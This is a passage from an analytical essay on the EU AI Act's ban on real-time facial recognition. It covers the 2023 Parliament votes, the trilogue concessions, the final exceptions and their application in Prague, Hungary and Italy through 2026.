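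Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported 335 votes for the ban and 235 against. Because the majority was in favour, these figures fit the vote on amendments 220 to 223, where "for" meant keeping the ban, better than a vote on an EPP amendment, where "for" meant weakening the ban. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso also reported 233 votes for the EPP's recital, which appears to be amendment 800, and 327 against.

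The exemption for missing children came much closer to passing. AMBER Alert Europe reported 268 votes for amendment 801, 300 against and 48 abstentions. The Irish Times also reported the figure of 300. Parliament voted on the amendment in parts, so this count is probably for the part on missing people.

The table's row on behavioural surveillance concerns an attempt to widen the bans, and its figures come from Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

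| Vote | Amendment | For | Against | Abstentions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the real-time ban without exemptions | probably 220–223 | 335 | 235 | not given | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso |
| EPP exemption for missing children | 801, probably first part | 268 | 300 | 48 | AMBER Alert Europe |
| EPP recital on benefits and risks | probably 800 | 233 | 327 | not given | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso |
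| Ban behavioural surveillance | 776 and 790 | 277 | 306 | 38 | Patrick Breyer |
| Whole position | all adopted amendments | 499 | 28 | 93 | European Parliament |

These figures differ from those of EDRi, which put the majorities on the biometric votes at between 38 and 94. The majority on the recital matches EDRi's 94, but these figures give majorities of 100 on keeping the ban and 32 on missing children, both outside that range. EDRi did not give the totals behind its margins. The differences are too small to change the result, but whether Parliament's majority was nearer to 32 or to 100 matters for the negotiations that followed.

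The majority was clearly fragile on missing children. The amendment would have passed if 17 members had switched sides, and there were more abstentions than the margin of defeat. The EPP had fewer than 180 members, so close to 90 of the votes for the exemption must have come from other groups. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian in Tudorache's own Renew group, said in a written statement that he opposed a complete ban and wanted to allow live use with a court's permission for especially serious crimes. Alessandro Panza of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, to which Buchheit also belonged, urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism. Sirpa Pietikäinen, a Finnish member of the EPP, dissented from her group, writing that caution about facial recognition was justified and calling Parliament's position a step in the right direction.

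The whole Act passed by a much wider margin because most EPP members accepted the text after their amendments failed. Benifei told Agence Europe that a very large majority of the group had supported it. The 499 votes in favour therefore reflect support for regulating AI in general, and many came from members who had just tried to weaken the ban on live RBI.

### The attempts to widen the bans

Members on the other side also lost votes. Their closest defeat concerned software that analyses how people behave, for example to alert a guard when someone lingers on a platform or a crowd starts to run. RBI rules do not cover this software because it does not need to identify anyone. Members from The Left, the social democrats and the Greens proposed amendment 790, which would have banned the sale and use of AI to detect, monitor or analyse people's behaviour at a distance in publicly accessible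 spaces (European Parliament, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). EDRi linked the proposal to France's plans to use this kind of surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics.

The proposal lost by 29 votes according to Breyer's figures, and by 27 according to EDRi. It still won nine more votes than the exemption for missing children did. Because it failed, the supermarket in the third case could still have used software that flagged any customer whose movements looked like stealing, even though Parliament would have stopped it from recognising a known shoplifter at the door.

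The broad wording may have reduced support. It contained no exception for safety, so as written it covered a system that warns station staff when somebody falls onto the tracks. A narrower ban, such as one on flagging individuals as suspicious, might have persuaded the 15 members who needed to change their votes.

The Left also wanted a total ban on biometric identification by the authorities. In the debate, Cornelia Ernst called for a ban on both live and retrospective facial recognition. This would have removed the police exception that the groups had negotiated in April, but Parliament kept it.

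Proposals on migration failed as well. *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, a press release by Aszódi for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, described one as a ban on systems that profile people by sensitive characteristics or predicted data to judge whether they pose a threat in migration, asylum or border control. Amnesty International, in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said Parliament had also failed to ban forecasting systems that authorities use to stop people from crossing borders. Karen Melchior of Renew had urged members to stop "heartless automated migration decision-making". Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish member of the EPP, had hoped the proposals would fall because AI could help Europe guard its borders and control migration. The adopted text did prohibit emotion recognition in border management, and its ban on real-time RBI applied to any border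 crossing that counted as a publicly accessible space. The Commission's definition of such spaces had left unclear whether some crossings and reception centres counted.

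## Jakubowska's reading of the vote and what became of the ban

### An achievement with reservations

On the day of the vote Jakubowska called it "the clearest signal yet" that Parliament put people's freedom in public spaces above private profits and "false claims of 'security'", in an EDRi statement carried by EUbusiness (2023). Five days later Chander and Jakubowska wrote that MEPs had "listened to the evidence", but much of their article repeats the statement almost word for word and adds little to it. Jakubowska gave a fuller account in an EDRi article of 27 June. She called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement to date, wrote that Parliament had "listened closely to all of our demands", and described the majorities as "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide". That last description is fair for most of the votes, but not for the one on missing children.

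Much of the June article is about what Parliament left out. Jakubowska thought post RBI could do as much harm as live RBI, so the exception for police disappointed her. She found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition in some settings as intrusive and pseudo-scientific and then allow it in others. She doubted Tudorache's argument that the bans protected migrants. She also pointed out that the Act covered only biometric systems with an AI component, which left the underlying databases mostly untouched. This gap matters because a camera can pick out only the people in the database behind it, so a government can widen the search by adding names without installing anything.

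Chander and Jakubowska regretted that Parliament had refused to let public-interest organisations bring complaints under the Act. That refusal matters a good deal for live facial recognition, because most people whose faces are checked never find out and so have no reason to complain themselves.

Jakubowska expected the negotiations with the Council to be hard. Several governments had said they would not accept bans on biometric identification, although Germany and Austria had openly objected to the wide use the Council proposed. She warned that "any exception to the ban will be like creating a mass surveillance roadmap", and argued that police could cite even counter-terrorism or the search for missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance. Her argument implies that even one narrow exemption would be enough to allow mass surveillance.

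Other members of the coalition were less enthusiastic about the vote. Amnesty International (2023) welcomed it but said it was "not a wholesale victory". Its adviser Mher Hakobyan said that no technical or legal fix could make RBI compatible with human rights, and wanted the final law to ban the development, sale and export of such systems as well as their use. Daniel Leufer of Access Now had said in May that a partial ban on post RBI was worse than none. They all wanted a full ban and differed mainly over how much credit to give Parliament for a partial one.

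### What the governments wanted

Investigate Europe, a team of investigative journalists, later obtained more than 100 documents from the closed meetings in which the member states' ambassadors prepared the Council's position. France had two aims that affected facial recognition: to exempt national security from the whole Act, and to add crimes to the list that would justify live use by police.

The French representative told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France, and the exclusion went into the law. A source on Parliament's side told the journalists, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." The exclusion applies no matter who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor.

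Investigate Europe probably exaggerated when it concluded that police could now freely use such systems at a climate protest if they had national security concerns. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a University of Amsterdam researcher quoted in the same article, pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice reads the national security exception very restrictively and expects governments to justify relying on it. But the exclusion also removes the need for prior approval, so a court could correct an abuse only after police had scanned the crowd.

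The bargaining over the crime list came late. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed a Euractiv report that by November 2023 Parliament was seriously considering limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. At the end of that month France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pressed for a longer list. Greece supported them and also wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban.

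The last trilogue opened on 6 December under Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency. Spain wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024 and before Hungary took over the presidency. An official in the room told Investigate Europe that the negotiators were exhausted and got to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks on other matters. They announced a deal on 8 December.

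### Why Parliament gave way

The leaked minutes come from the Council's side, so they are better evidence of what governments demanded than of why Parliament agreed. The Reclaim Your Face coalition wrote in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that pressure from law enforcement representatives had "cornered" Parliament. The deadline and lack of sleep probably also made it harder for Parliament to resist.

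Parliament was also in a weak position from the start. The AI Act, and therefore any ban, needed the Council's consent. Parliament's majority in the closest of the biometric votes had been only 38 by EDRi's count, and the governments could see that. Benifei had openly treated the comprehensive ban as an opening demand, so he presumably expected to give some of it up.

Parliament gave up its demand that the live ban have no exceptions and cover private companies. It also gave up the ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. It kept the ban on scraping images for face databases, and the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also appeared to have kept a limit on post RBI that let police use it only to pursue serious cross-border crimes.

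Later in December, the governments got Parliament to delete that limit in what were supposed to be technical talks. According to Reclaim Your Face, the Spanish negotiators had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for the liberals, said that the text drafted by 22 December let police use retrospective facial recognition without a court's approval. She called it an "attack on civil rights" in remarks reported in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. After the deal had been announced, the campaign therefore lost most of the ban on post RBI, which was probably the part of Parliament's text it had influenced most.

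### Had the law legalised facial recognition?

The day after the deal, Jakubowska said in EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) that it was hard to be excited about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". She credited Parliament with having fought hard to limit the damage, and EDRi conceded in the same press release that the conditions on live use were narrower than the governments had wanted. Hakobyan was harsher, saying in Amnesty International's response that the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance".

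Parliament's lead negotiators told their colleagues that they had ruled out biometric mass surveillance. The official who described the last night to Investigate Europe defended the outcome by saying that an independent national authority would have to authorise every system. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that took no part in the talks, also describes the three exceptions as narrow.

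The Act did not itself legalise live facial recognition. It generally prohibits police from using it and lets each government decide whether to adopt the exceptions in national law. But no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, as Jakubowska wrote in EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), and police who wanted it had to argue that their general powers were enough. "Taken steps" is about right, because a government could now copy a list of permitted purposes from EU law and present the result as compliance.

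In that May 2024 article, Jakubowska, by then EDRi's Head of Policy, called the bans "full of holes" but saw two reasons for hope. Governments could still refuse to adopt the exceptions, and the EU had accepted, despite opposition from industry and conservative lawmakers, that some AI systems should be illegal.

### The final rules

Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and it became Regulation 2024/1689. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 bans real-time RBI by police in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

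- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a set list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

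The exception for suspects is much tighter than in the Commission's 2021 draft. The list has 16 offences instead of 32, and the sentence threshold has risen from three years to four. "Environmental crime" is still on the list, so the exception may still cover Jakubowska's example of a smuggler of exotic plants. The exception for missing people is looser, because the draft had covered missing children only as potential victims of crime.

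Police need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop at once and delete the data, according to the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. According to the European Parliament's summary, police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and limit each use in time, place and the people covered, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based on a match alone.

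Post RBI is high-risk but not banned. Article 26 requires police who search recorded material for a suspect to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, but the threat of a crime can count as a link, which Reclaim Your Face considered far too vague.

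These rules reverse Parliament's position on the child missing at the railway station. In a country that has adopted the exception, police can run the child's photograph against the live cameras without suspecting a crime. The exception goes slightly further than Jeroen Lenaers had argued for in the 2023 debate, because it also covers missing adults.

In the murder case, police can search a database for the face in last night's footage without authorisation, because they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time. Once they have a name and want to trace that person through other recordings, they need authorisation. Parliament's text would have banned both searches in an ordinary murder investigation and required a judge's approval for them in any case where they were allowed. The final rule treats murder more sensibly, but it is a much weaker check on the police.

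The ban again does not cover a supermarket that wants to recognise shoplifters. Article 5, in the version Mishcon de Reya reprints, leaves biometric processing for purposes other than law enforcement to the GDPR. Within the campaign, Reclaim Your Face complained after the deal that the restrictions would not apply to private companies, while EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) told activists that the Act already treated such use as prohibited. Reclaim Your Face's complaint is closer to the text. The supermarket faces the GDPR's prohibition, which has the exceptions that had let Brøndby IF scan its supporters since 2019.

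### Prague airport

The Czech police had used live facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018 or 2019. By the end of June 2025 it had helped them detain 155 wanted people, about two a month, according to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*. In August the police switched the system off because the Act now required court approval, which they did not have. The Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), an EDRi member that had complained about the cameras since 2021, argued in EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* that the preceding six months of use had been illegal.

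So far this counts against Jakubowska's warning. The police had used the system for years without a judge's approval. A long complaint to the data protection authority had not stopped them, but the Act did, even with its exceptions.

Then the operator applied to the High Court in Prague, which approved the system at the end of 2025. This was the first practical application of Article 5, according to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*. The court accepted that the cameras could make people feel constantly watched, but it allowed them because they stood only at busy points, away from shops and rest areas, and because the system ran in isolation with a person checking every match. The court also thought border controls and ordinary cameras could not identify people as quickly.

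The permit can last up to 12 months, according to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026). It covers suspects in serious crimes, missing people, victims, threats to life and terrorist attacks, which is every purpose the Act allows. Kilian Gross had defended the exceptions in 2021 with examples that would each have ended within days. The Prague system can check everyone who passes the airport's busiest points against a police database for up to a year, which is much closer to the continuous use that the EDPB and EDPS had predicted.

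The cameras were still off in late February 2026, but the police were preparing to restart them. Jan Vobořil of IuRe expected the rules for airports to spread to other public spaces. The Prague case has evidence for both sides, but the permit supports Jakubowska's reading more than the shutdown weakens it, because other courts can follow the permit's reasoning.

### Stadiums, shops and festivals

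Private operators in the Czech Republic have found it harder to use facial recognition, at least for identifying people. In May 2026, after fans of the football club Slavia Prague invaded the pitch, its president, Jaroslav Tvrdík, complained that EU law kept the club from using its facial recognition system, worth 16 million crowns (EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition*). The club had bought the system before it was allowed to use it. After the pitch invasion, it wanted to switch the system on anyway but backed down, probably for fear of the fines, as Trojánek (2026) reports in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*.

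Trojánek also describes a chain of tobacconists that estimates customers' age and sex from their faces to choose which advertisements to show them. Another example is a music festival that photographed visitors at the gate and linked each photograph to a chip in the visitor's wristband. Even Parliament's version of the ban on RBI would probably not have stopped either, because neither picks strangers out of a crowd by searching a police-style watchlist.

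### Hungary and Italy

Hungary passed a law in 2025 that banned Pride marches and permitted live facial recognition against protesters. EDRi argues that the law violates the AI Act, and joined a broad coalition in demanding urgent action from the European Commission. If EDRi is right, the case is more about enforcement than about the Act's exceptions. A government that breaks the existing rules would have broken a complete ban too, though it would have had fewer ways to argue that its law was legal. The case better supports Marcel Kolaja's warning in the 2023 debate about such a system in the hands of a country's worst politician.

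Italy is the clearest case in Jakubowska's favour. In June 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree to adapt national law to the AI Act, including rules on police use of AI (Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026)). Articles 8 and 9 covered real-time remote biometric identification for preventive purposes, and separate rules covered retrospective use. One submission to the parliamentary hearings, published by the Camera dei deputati, called for Article 8 to be deleted.

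They did not get that, but the government did add safeguards after a rebuke from Brussels and a week of quarrelling between two of the governing parties. The version the cabinet approved on 4 August requires both a prosecutor and a judge to check each request, rules out a permanent biometric archive and has images deleted after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The basic scheme for facial recognition stayed the same (Vinciguerra, *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, 2026). By 1 October Italy had switched on live facial recognition (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, 2026).

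The government wrote the exceptions in EU law into a decree and started using the technology within months, which is what Jakubowska meant by a roadmap. This does not mean mass surveillance will follow. The double check goes beyond what the Act requires, but how far it restrains the police will depend on how often prosecutors and judges refuse requests.

### The AI Omnibus

In June 2026 Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The package added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people without their consent, and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* mentions no change to the ban on live RBI.

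The postponement delays the safeguards for post RBI in Article 26, which are among the high-risk obligations. In its guide, EDRi had expected them to apply from about the middle of 2026. Until they do, police searches of recorded images depend on data protection law and whatever national rules exist. The Czech police, for example, can compare a photograph of an unknown person with about 20 million pictures from identity cards and passports. They say they use the system for purposes such as identifying the dead, but IuRe points out that it could equally identify people at a demonstration.

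Data protection law can stop such projects, though often late. Greece's data protection authority ruled that the police's "Smart Policing" programme, which included facial recognition software, was unlawful, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. By then the programme had cost €4 million.
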